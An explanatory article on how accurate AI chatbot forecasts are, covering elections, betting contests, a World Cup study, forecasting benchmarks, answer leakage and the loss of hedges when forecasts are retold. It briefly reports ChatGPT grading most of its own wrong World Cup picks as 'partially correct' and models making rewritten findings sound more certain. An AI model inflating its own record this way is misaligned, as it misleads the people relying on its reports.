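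Nobody has measured the correlation for Wheeler's ten chatbots, so 0.9 is only an illustration. It also has to be the correlation of their errors, because accurate forecasts agree with each other too. The governors' races are a small example of shared error. All ten chatbots named a figure between 24 and 27, and all ten were too low. If each had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the rest, the chance of all ten missing in the same direction would have been 1 in 512.

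There is some evidence that chatbots rely on different sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok favoured the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. But if both sources report the same poll, and the pollster reached too few Democrats, both chatbots will repeat the error. Their different citations then make them look more independent than they are.

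### Which candidate fits, and which will win

Some published "AI readings" of an election come from answers that weren't predictions. From September 2026 until the midterms, the website Alaska News ran a project called Voting Monitor, which put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok almost every day. According to Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026), the site posed as an undecided voter with one main concern and asked which candidate fit best. The candidates were labeled with letters, and sometimes a chatbot replied with only a letter.

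A chatbot can consider a candidate the best fit for a voter who wants a strong military and still expect that candidate to lose. Voting Monitor's *Alaska Senate Race 2026* nevertheless put the chatbots' picks in a table with betting odds and polls. On 1 November the figures for the two main candidates were:

| Candidate | Share of chatbot answers | Market odds | Polls | "Composite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
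| Dan Sullivan (Republican) | 53% | 27% | 43% | 41% |
| Mary Peltola (Democrat) | 43% | 74% | 46% | 55% |

The composite matches a plain average of the other three columns, but those columns measure different things. The first is how often chatbots named the candidate as the best fit, the second is a chance of winning, and the third is a share of the vote. A candidate with a narrow lead in votes can have a large lead in the odds, so the polls and the market may both have been right about Peltola. Her composite score of 55% is neither a chance of winning nor a share of anything. Voting Monitor labelled the page "Not a forecast", which is true of the first column, but readers will naturally take a table of odds, polls and a combined score as a forecast.

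The first column also depends on the imaginary voter's concerns. The four chatbots named Sullivan in 94% to 100% of their answers on veterans and the military, and Peltola in every answer on Native subsistence. If Voting Monitor had asked about veterans more often, Sullivan's share would have risen without any change in the race.

The project's home page, Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, ran this comparison as a news item about the race for governor of Alaska. Chatbots picked the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, about 49% of the time, markets gave him an 87.5% chance of winning, and polls put him at 48% of the vote. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded from these figures that "the chatbots, markets and polls are reading this race the same way", and GPT-5.5 checked the sentence. Another comparison further down the page showed the leading Republican 2.4 points ahead in the polls.

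A reader who took the chatbots' picks as forecasts would have been wrong about two of the closest Senate races. The chatbots favoured the Republican by 11 points in Iowa and 12 in Maine, but according to Scott, Democrats won both seats. The reader would have been right about Ohio, where the chatbots favoured the Democratic winner by 23 points. These results are not evidence of how well chatbots forecast, because nobody had asked them for forecasts.

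The lettered options probably made the chatbots more decisive. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT for voting advice from their own accounts in the last days of the campaign. Only 2 of the 576 answers contained an outright recommendation. Answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations. A journalist who asks from a personal account may therefore get a different answer from the one readers would get.

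Without odds or polls to copy, the four chatbots often disagreed. On 42% of identical questions, at least one named a different candidate from the others. In Texas, when the voter's concern was the cost of living, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini named the Democrat 222 of 230 times, while Grok named the Republican 79 of 80 times.

### A weekly contest with ChatGPT

Sports sites publish chatbot forecasts more regularly than anyone else, and some track the results. Since September 2026, Fox News' sports site OutKick has run a season-long contest in which a human bettor and ChatGPT each choose five bets a week on American football's National Football League (NFL). ChatGPT lost all five in the first week, which Fox News' *Human vs. ChatGPT NFL Week 2 betting picks* (2026), reposted by a Maryland radio station, called a "disastrous 0-5 debut". After three weeks, ChatGPT had won 5 bets and lost 10, while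 the human had won 9 and lost 6 (Zaksheske, 2026, *Human NFL analyst extends lead over GPT with 9-6 record*).

Keeping a public record is much better than quoting only the hits, but three weeks of results are very weak evidence of skill. Bookmakers set most of these bets so that each outcome happens about half the time. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would win 5 or fewer out of 15 about 15% of the time, and 9 or more about 30% of the time. Even in a full season of 18 weeks, each side makes only 90 bets. A bettor who can win 55% of them, which is excellent, should expect about 50 wins, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well in about one season in six.

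The betting site Covers publishes an AI's predicted final score for every game. Even the most common NFL score occurs in only one or two games out of a hundred, so these exact predictions will nearly always be wrong. In October, Covers' *NFL AI Picks Week 6* (2026) credited the scores to ChatGPT, with betting picks "based on the latest Kalshi odds". By December, Covers' *NFL AI Picks Week 13* (2026) credited them to "our AI model". To check the forecaster's record, a reader would first have to find out whether the two names refer to the same system.

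### Four chatbots and a bookmaker at the World Cup

The best test of whether chatbots add anything to the odds comes from the 2026 World Cup. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches through the same apps ordinary users have. About 24 hours before each kickoff, they gave every chatbot the same prompt, which told it to search the web, give probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes, and bet up to $100 of pretend money. They also told it that this was a research study and that it should not refuse. After the match, each chatbot saw the final score and assessed its own forecast.

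For comparison, the researchers turned bookmakers' odds into probabilities by removing the bookmaker's margin. Since each match has three possible results, their Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probability and the actual outcome for all three. The score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who gives each result a one-in-three chance scores 0.67.

| Forecaster | Correct picks | Brier score | Forecasts that mention odds | Return on bets |
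|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 69 of 104 | 0.4705 | 100% | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71 | 0.4729 | 92% | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 68 | 0.4828 | 12% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 71 | 0.4706 | not among the extremes | +10.3% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 71 | 0.4688 | | +10.0% for $100 on every favourite |

All four chatbots had the same favourite in 96 matches, or 92%. In the other eight, the odds were close to even and one chatbot disagreed with the other three. Gemini disagreed six times and Claude twice, so ChatGPT and Grok always had the same favourite. The table shows Claude two correct picks behind ChatGPT, so Claude must have been wrong both times it disagreed. Gemini would have had three more correct picks if it had gone with the majority all six times.

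When all four chatbots picked the same team, readers had no more reason to expect it to win than if they had asked only ChatGPT. The totals imply that the 96 unanimous picks were right about 68% of the time, and ChatGPT was right in 68% of all matches.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the chatbots agreed because they were mostly reading the bookmakers' odds and restating them. Each chatbot's probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the bookmakers' at between 0.97 and 0.99. This explanation fits Claude, which mentioned the odds in every forecast. Gemini is harder to explain, because it wrote almost entirely about attack, defence and form, yet its probabilities were still close to the market's. It may have read the odds without mentioning them, or the football news it read may have led to similar probabilities, since bookmakers follow that news too. In either case, a forecast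 that never mentions betting can still add little information to the odds.

These correlations are between forecasts, so they can't go into the formula for independent forecasters, which needs the correlation between errors. Shared misses don't prove a shared bias, because every sensible forecaster gets a genuine upset wrong. The paper lists eight matches that all four chatbots got wrong, but its accuracy figures imply about 30 over the whole tournament, and the eight are probably those from the knockout rounds. In one of the eight, all four picked France to beat Spain, the eventual champions. When the chatbots looked back at their wrong picks, they most often said they had overlooked the weaker team's defensive organisation, which does suggest a common weakness.

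The paper's headline result, that no chatbot beat the market, is true of the Brier score over all 104 matches, but Claude trailed by only 0.0017. On log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, Grok and Claude finished slightly ahead of the market. Three of the four chatbots also had better Brier scores than the market in the knockout rounds, and Gemini did in the group stage, although the paper reports that the market led in both. It would be fairer to call the result a tie, though the comparison favored the chatbots because the knockout odds were opening prices, while the chatbots could look up later odds and team news the day before the match.

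Matching the market is still a good performance. A user who wants a sensible probability for tomorrow's match can get one from any of the four, though most of the credit belongs to the people who set the odds. All four were somewhat underconfident, because their favourites won more often than they had predicted. The same was true of the bookmakers, whose odds implied about a 48% chance for teams that won 62% of the time. That may only mean that the tournament had fewer upsets than usual.

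The chatbots differed far more in betting than in forecasting. Claude saw the odds every time, yet 58% of its bets went against the market's favourite, and it lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. Grok bet against the favourite only five times and came out ahead, so the paper is wrong to say that betting against the market lost money for all four chatbots. Still, five bets are too few to prove anything. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have won $1,041, more than any chatbot made, though that strategy would have done worse in a tournament with more upsets.

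The chatbots also differed in how they rated their own mistakes. Gemini labelled 86% of its wrong picks "incorrect". ChatGPT did so for only 36% and labelled another 55% "partially correct", although each forecast had a single favourite, which did not win. A news site that asks a chatbot how its predictions turned out could easily publish a record better than the actual one.

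## How accurate chatbot forecasts are now

The chatbots in the World Cup study matched the bookmakers, but only on football and mostly by reading the odds. Two long-running competitions that also cover politics, economics, business and science compare AI forecasts with those of people chosen for their skill. In both, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the people. But these systems do far more work on each question than an ordinary chatbot does, so a chatbot's answer deserves less trust, though how much less depends on the kind of question.

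### The best systems against expert forecasters

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system came from Cassi AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

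In October 2025, the best model was still clearly behind superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old, however. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and none since. The AI systems answered later questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison of AI with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute also warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with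 superforecasters for autumn 2026. Early leads can also disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human scores. Ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then combines the Pros' forecasts and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

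100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A score of zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.0, which means that they typically gave the actual result about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. The latest figure is −0.26, a difference of about 0.3%, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. That is far too small to tell apart from luck. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten Pros beat every single bot, but in the spring nine of them had.

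Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, another contest on the site. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

### What separates a forecasting system from one reply

Most of these systems run on the same models as the consumer chatbots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual addition as a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process. Cassi's scaffold breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and chooses a final probability.

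Metaculus also runs simpler bots, which show how much the extra work helps. Each uses one model, a summary of recent news and one prompt. The prompt contains the exact rules for deciding the question and instructions to note how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". A bot of this kind won the tournament in early 2025. By spring 2026, none was in the top ten of 173 bots, and only one, running GPT-5.1, was in the top twenty.

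A request for bitcoin's year-end price gives a chatbot much less help than this prompt does. Even the order in which the model writes things can matter. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Its average Brier score improved from 0.269 when it answered directly, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, to 0.246 when it reasoned first.

Averaging forecasts from several bots has limited benefit. On the spring questions, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because each new member was weaker than the last. In the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A news site therefore won't reproduce what makes the best systems accurate by polling every chatbot it can find.

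General chatbots are catching up with scaffolded systems. A chatbot that spends several minutes searching and checking already does part of what a scaffold does, unlike one that answers in a few seconds. Readers of a republished forecast can rarely tell which kind produced it.

### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can also train a model to forecast. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one language model to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and a second to filter them, leaving about 52,000. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on these questions by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

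The choice of score turned out to matter a great deal. For each question, the model names an answer and gives a probability q that it is right. One version of the Brier score pays

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a probability q, the average score is 2pq − q². As with the ordinary Brier score, the model does best when q = p. Its average score is then p², which is tiny for hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with a stated probability of zero. The model trained on this score answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

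Rewarding each right answer with one point and ignoring q had the opposite result. This gave the model no incentive to report its uncertainty accurately, and its Brier-type score fell below zero, which is worse than if it had never claimed to know anything. Chandak and colleagues then added the two rewards together. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earned 0.11 on average, and setting q = p still gave the highest average reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and both accuracy and calibration improved.

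The finished model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, on 302 test questions from May to August 2025. The questions came from news outlets not used in training. Some larger models named the right answer more often. Giving models five short passages from news articles, all published at least a month before the answer was known, raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. All of these models are now old, but the experiment shows that forecasting skill depends on training for it as well as on general ability, so a chatbot that is excellent at mathematics may still be poorly calibrated about elections.

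### Models that see only the question

Two studies of prediction-market questions tested models without search. One of them, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026), tested six models' probability forecasts on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market. On the questions resolved after June 2025, about half of the total, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Giving every question a probability equal to the overall share that resolved "yes" would have scored 0.216.

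The models' error was therefore 11% to 15% lower than that of a forecaster who knows only the base rate, a real but small gain. The newer Claude versions did no better than the older ones, and the smaller Qwen model did worse than the base rate. The newest model in the study came out about a year ago, and none of the models could look anything up, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots with search. They do suggest what to expect when a chatbot answers from memory.

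The models also tended to miss on the same questions. The correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62 on the later questions. Some of this correlation only reflects how hard the questions were. But these models couldn't have been reading the same web pages, so chatbots may make similar mistakes even without common sources.

Nel (2025) introduced KalshiBench in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* and tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. Nel reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate and that GPT-5.2 was the worst calibrated.

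The second finding is probably a scoring mistake. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer, then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". Nel's accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a number under 50 only once. That number must usually have been its confidence in its own answer, so a "no" given with 90% confidence would have been scored as a 90% chance of "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, so their Brier scores and comparison with the base rate are unreliable too.

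Nel's figures for average confidence and for errors at high confidence don't have this problem, because they depend on how sure the model was of its own answer. The gap in this table is the difference between the first two columns:

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Gap in points | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
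| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, though less so than Nel concluded. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, so the models had only a little skill to justify their confidence. The last column is the most useful for a reader because it shows that forecasts that sounded nearly certain were wrong between one time in seven and one time in three.

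### Topic and recent news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared six topics, with 25 yes-or-no questions on each from the first seven months of 2025. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each question twice, once alone and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was written. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct answers was:

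| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

These results are not a reliable ranking of where chatbots have the most skill. Geopolitics questions are often about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. If 85% of the 25 questions ended in "no", a forecaster who always said "no" would do as well as the models. The samples are small enough that a single question changes a model's score by four points. In the Polymarket study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on geopolitics and Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on it, with the same 34 questions.

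Reading the news also led to some mistakes. Without news, one model correctly doubted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be above 6,050 on 13 June. After reading about record highs, it changed its answer to "yes". The model had also correctly said that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but it changed its answer after headlines suggested that they were likely to rise, treating talk of a rise as if the government had already decided on one. A question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, was answered wrongly because the news snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

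Across all topics, news slightly lowered average accuracy, whereas it clearly helped in Chandak and colleagues' experiment. The type of question may explain the difference. It is hard to name Ukraine's next prime minister without information about the candidates, so almost any relevant article helps. On a yes-or-no question, a model can do fairly well without news by predicting that the status quo will continue, and a stream of exciting headlines may lead it to predict a change instead.

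Karkar and Chopra say that skill also depends on how people ask, but they varied only the topic and the news, not the wording of the questions. Their Brier scores are doubtful for the same reason as Nel's. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, far worse than a coin toss.

### Share prices

All 11 bitcoin answers published in September predicted a rise. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found the same optimism in a much larger sample. They randomly picked 500 cases, each one stock in one month between 1926 and 2023, and gave GPT-4o the stock's monthly returns for the previous ten years without naming the company. They asked it for the next month's expected return and a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual return.

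GPT-4o predicted an average monthly stock return of 2.0%, while the actual average was 1.12%. Compounded over a year, those are gains of about 27% and 14%. The ranges it gave with 80% confidence contained the actual return only 69% of the time. Ranges made by cutting off the highest and lowest tenths of past returns contained it 78% of the time. When GPT-4o's ranges missed, the actual return was usually above them. Because a few stocks rise enormously in a month, its forecasts could be too high for the typical stock and still underestimate how often large gains happen.

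In another test, GPT-4o ranked ten unnamed stocks for the coming week from their last 12 weeks of returns, in 1,283 contests. It put the most weight on the latest weeks and expected recent winners to keep winning. Stocks that have just risen tend to fall back over such short periods, so the ones it ranked higher tended to do worse. Human participants in the same contests made a similar mistake.

Better prompts helped only partly. Chen and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning and instructions to avoid human biases. Their most effective prompt, which had GPT-4o first reflect on a well-known study of the bias, reduced the excess weight on recent returns by about 30%. Asking for a price instead of a return made little difference, but GPT-4o's forecasts were more optimistic when it was given charts of returns than charts of prices.

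GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models may do better, although Google's later Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in much the same way when forecasting the whole stock market. More generally, Xu and colleagues found no established evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised statistical models. In one experiment they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

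### When the answer leaks into the test

Waiting for events is slow, so many researchers test models on questions whose answers are already known. The test is fair only if the model has no access to those answers. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can get them either from its training text or from the material it receives with the question.

Pham and Cunningham relied on a training cutoff to rule out the first kind. Li and colleagues tried to do the same for Polymarket, but the date they chose was too early. They counted a question as new if it was resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but three of the four Claude models have later listed cutoffs, one of them in January 2026, so those three could have learned some of the answers. This seems not to have helped them much, because Claude Opus 4.1, the only one with an earlier cutoff, had the best score.

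Search causes the second kind of leak. A researcher can limit a search to articles published before a certain date, but newspapers update old articles, and later events can influence which pages rank highest. Karkar and Chopra found later articles among their results despite a date limit and had to remove them. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines and used monthly snapshots of the news. Even then, more than 40% of the questions their software selected contained the answer in the question text. When they left these leaks in the training data, the model became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

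*AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system called AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. Leaks would account for the whole difference if they turned average forecasts into perfect ones on just under 3% of the questions.

Live competitions such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments provide the best evidence available, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in. Their results, though, are for models that are already a few months old.

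### What a chatbot adds, by kind of question

Most AI forecasts are less accurate than the prediction market price when one is available. ForecastBench gives its entrants the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and Dominus calculated what they would score by copying it. On ForecastBench's scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Copying the price gets 70.9. The benchmark's own basic models, which lack the tools of a full system, typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. So nearly all of their apparent skill came from the market, and adjusting the price made their forecasts slightly less accurate. These figures include many older models, but 442 of the 527 entries Dominus tested were also significantly less accurate than the market.

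Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the most likely exceptions. On 11 August they scored 76.6 and 75.6 on these questions, about five points more than copying would earn. Dominus argues that both results should be taken seriously because other people had singled out these two forecasters beforehand. That argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute had chosen it for its high score on what must have been many of the same questions. Other evidence comes from people selling such systems. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes it, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them. The best systems probably add some information to market prices. The World Cup study and ForecastBench both suggest that a reader should look up the price instead of asking an ordinary chatbot.

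The evidence that chatbots improve on election polls is much weaker than the evidence that they repeat them, as Wheeler's ten chatbots did for the Senate.

AI forecasts are most useful where there is no price or poll to copy. The Metaculus tournaments include questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the prompt for the site's own bots contains no market price. The best bots still matched the Pros. In the spring they did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers, though there were only 21. An ordinary chatbot with search can probably give a reasonable estimate on such questions too, and often nobody else has published one.

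Nobody has shown that chatbots have any skill at predicting the exact price of a share or a cryptocurrency months ahead. They can describe how uncertain the price is, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a simple calculation from past prices does that at least as well.

Chatbots are also unproven on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened. Headlines often depend on such questions, as when a chatbot predicts how an election result would affect the economy. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on them. Questions about cause and effect are even harder to check, because nobody can observe the economy that the other party would have produced.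 The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

Alexander writes that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI itself every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics) before the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

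## What is lost in retelling, and how publication can change the outcome

A well-calibrated forecast helps readers only if its probability reaches them. Nobody seems to have measured how often publishers keep the hedge in a chatbot's answer. The closest evidence comes from health news, where journalists also shorten supplied text, in this case press releases. Researchers at Cardiff University have compared thousands of news stories with the press releases they were based on.

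### Do caveats survive?

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, the scientific papers they described and 668 news stories that followed. They looked for claims that went further than the paper and checked whether the exaggeration was already in the press release.

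| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists passed on exaggerations far more often than they added them. They also passed on caveats, though less reliably. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), by the same group, added 534 press releases from scientific journals. When a release included a caveat about cause and effect, 46% of the news stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage, since 63% of the releases with such a caveat got coverage, compared with 47% of those without.

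These are correlations, and releases with caveats may differ from the rest in other ways. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). They suggested adding a sentence to about half of the releases, chosen at random, on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse.

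Such a statement appeared in 15% of the news stories from the releases with a suggestion and 10% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The trial was a weak test because press offices rejected many suggestions and wrote many caveats of their own, so 40% of the releases with a suggestion ended up with a statement, compared with 17% of the others. When Adams and colleagues grouped the releases by what they contained instead of by random assignment, 20% of the stories had a statement if the release did, and under 1% if it didn't. If the releases caused that difference, a gap of 23 points between the groups' releases should produce a gap of nearly 5 points in the news, which is what the trial found. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the releases caused the difference.

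The best-supported lesson for forecasts is that journalists rarely add a caveat their source left out. If an assistant answers only "Spain", readers will probably see only that.

The survival rates of 20% and 46% are harder to apply to chatbot forecasts. Scientists and press officers write a release to be quoted, whereas the writer who shortens a chatbot's answer also wrote the prompt and may have asked for no hedge. Readers also can't check the forecast against an unpublished conversation, as they could check a health story against the paper. But a probability is part of the forecast, so it may be harder to cut than a separate sentence about study design.

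Losses also add up when outlets copy each other. If each retelling kept 46% of hedges, 21% would remain after two retellings and 10% after three. Perplexity's hedge about Spain remained after the first retelling but not the second.

### When a language model does the retelling

Writers now also use language models to summarise and rewrite. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantities and described whole groups of people or things, changed a result from past to present tense, or recommended an action.

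When DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 summarised texts, the share with a broad conclusion rose by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. With Claude models it rose by at most 20 points. Three of the GPT and DeepSeek models also summarised 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

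The change of tense matters most for forecasts. "ChatGPT put Spain first on 9 June" describes one answer on one day, while "ChatGPT puts Spain first" sounds as if the answer still holds. But human headline writers make the same change by convention, so the models may have learned it from them.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, though it helped with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All ten models are now old.

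Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer models and measured something closer to a hedge. They gave each model single sentences that reported scientific findings and asked it to rewrite them as if for the New York Times. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain. These are the results for the largest model they tested from each of three companies:

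| Model | Rewrites that sounded more certain | Rewrites that sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Most models in the study added certainty more often than they removed it, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite on this task, so a news desk can't correct for the error without knowing which model it used. When people wrote news versions of the same findings, they changed the certainty in 24% of them, though they may have had more information than the one sentence.

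The measurements are rough. Belem and colleagues had people compare the same kinds of sentences, and the people they asked agreed only weakly about which was more certain. The judging model matched the average opinion somewhat better than a typical person did.

Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions about accuracy, balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. About 40% of the rewrites still changed how certain the sentence sounded.

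Belem and colleagues also had models rewrite their own output up to five times. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but sentences from radiology reports, which contain more hedges, became more distorted with further rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. Forecasts are also full of hedges, so they may behave more like the radiology reports, but nobody has tested this.

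### What newsroom rules miss

The Associated Press told its staff in August 2023 to treat the output of generative AI tools as "unvetted source material". This rule works well for claims about the past, which a reporter can confirm or drop, but less well for forecasts. In June, a reporter can confirm that ChatGPT picked Spain to win in July, but not that Spain will win. An article can therefore follow the rule and still mislead readers about how reliable the forecast is.

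Reporters can check what a forecast is based on. NDTV could have traced Copilot's 16% to Opta and the betting markets and credited them in the summary. A reporter could ask a chatbot where its XRP figure came from and print the answer, or say that the chatbot gave no source.

Disclosure rules don't solve the problem either. Under the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and its partners published in November 2023, outlets should disclose any use of AI that significantly affects their content. Articles about chatbot forecasts already disclose it in the headline, because the AI is the selling point. Readers also need the prompt, the date, the number of attempts and the full answer, which a label such as "according to ChatGPT" omits.

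### How readers take a forecast

Even if a probability survives, readers may misunderstand it. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. In the strongest case, the researchers treated 55% of the vote as equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. Participants then estimated both figures:

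| Forecast shown | Average estimate of vote share | Average estimate of chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide, but also thought the candidate was less likely to win than the forecast implied. About 9% of those who saw only a probability estimated a vote share nearly equal to it, which suggests that they had confused the two.

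The two forecasts were less equivalent than the researchers assumed. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points. With a margin of error that small, a candidate on 55% would be almost certain to win, whereas an 87% chance of winning implies a margin of error of about nine points. The mismatch probably didn't affect people's answers much, since showing the margin of error made no difference to them.

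Nate Silver, the founder of the election forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment showed people to be underconfident, not overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and couldn't find the evidence for Silver's claim, but it is in the table, where people shown an 87% chance of winning estimated it at 69.9%. Silver was right about how people judged the chance of winning, and Westwood and colleagues were right about how people judged the margin of victory.

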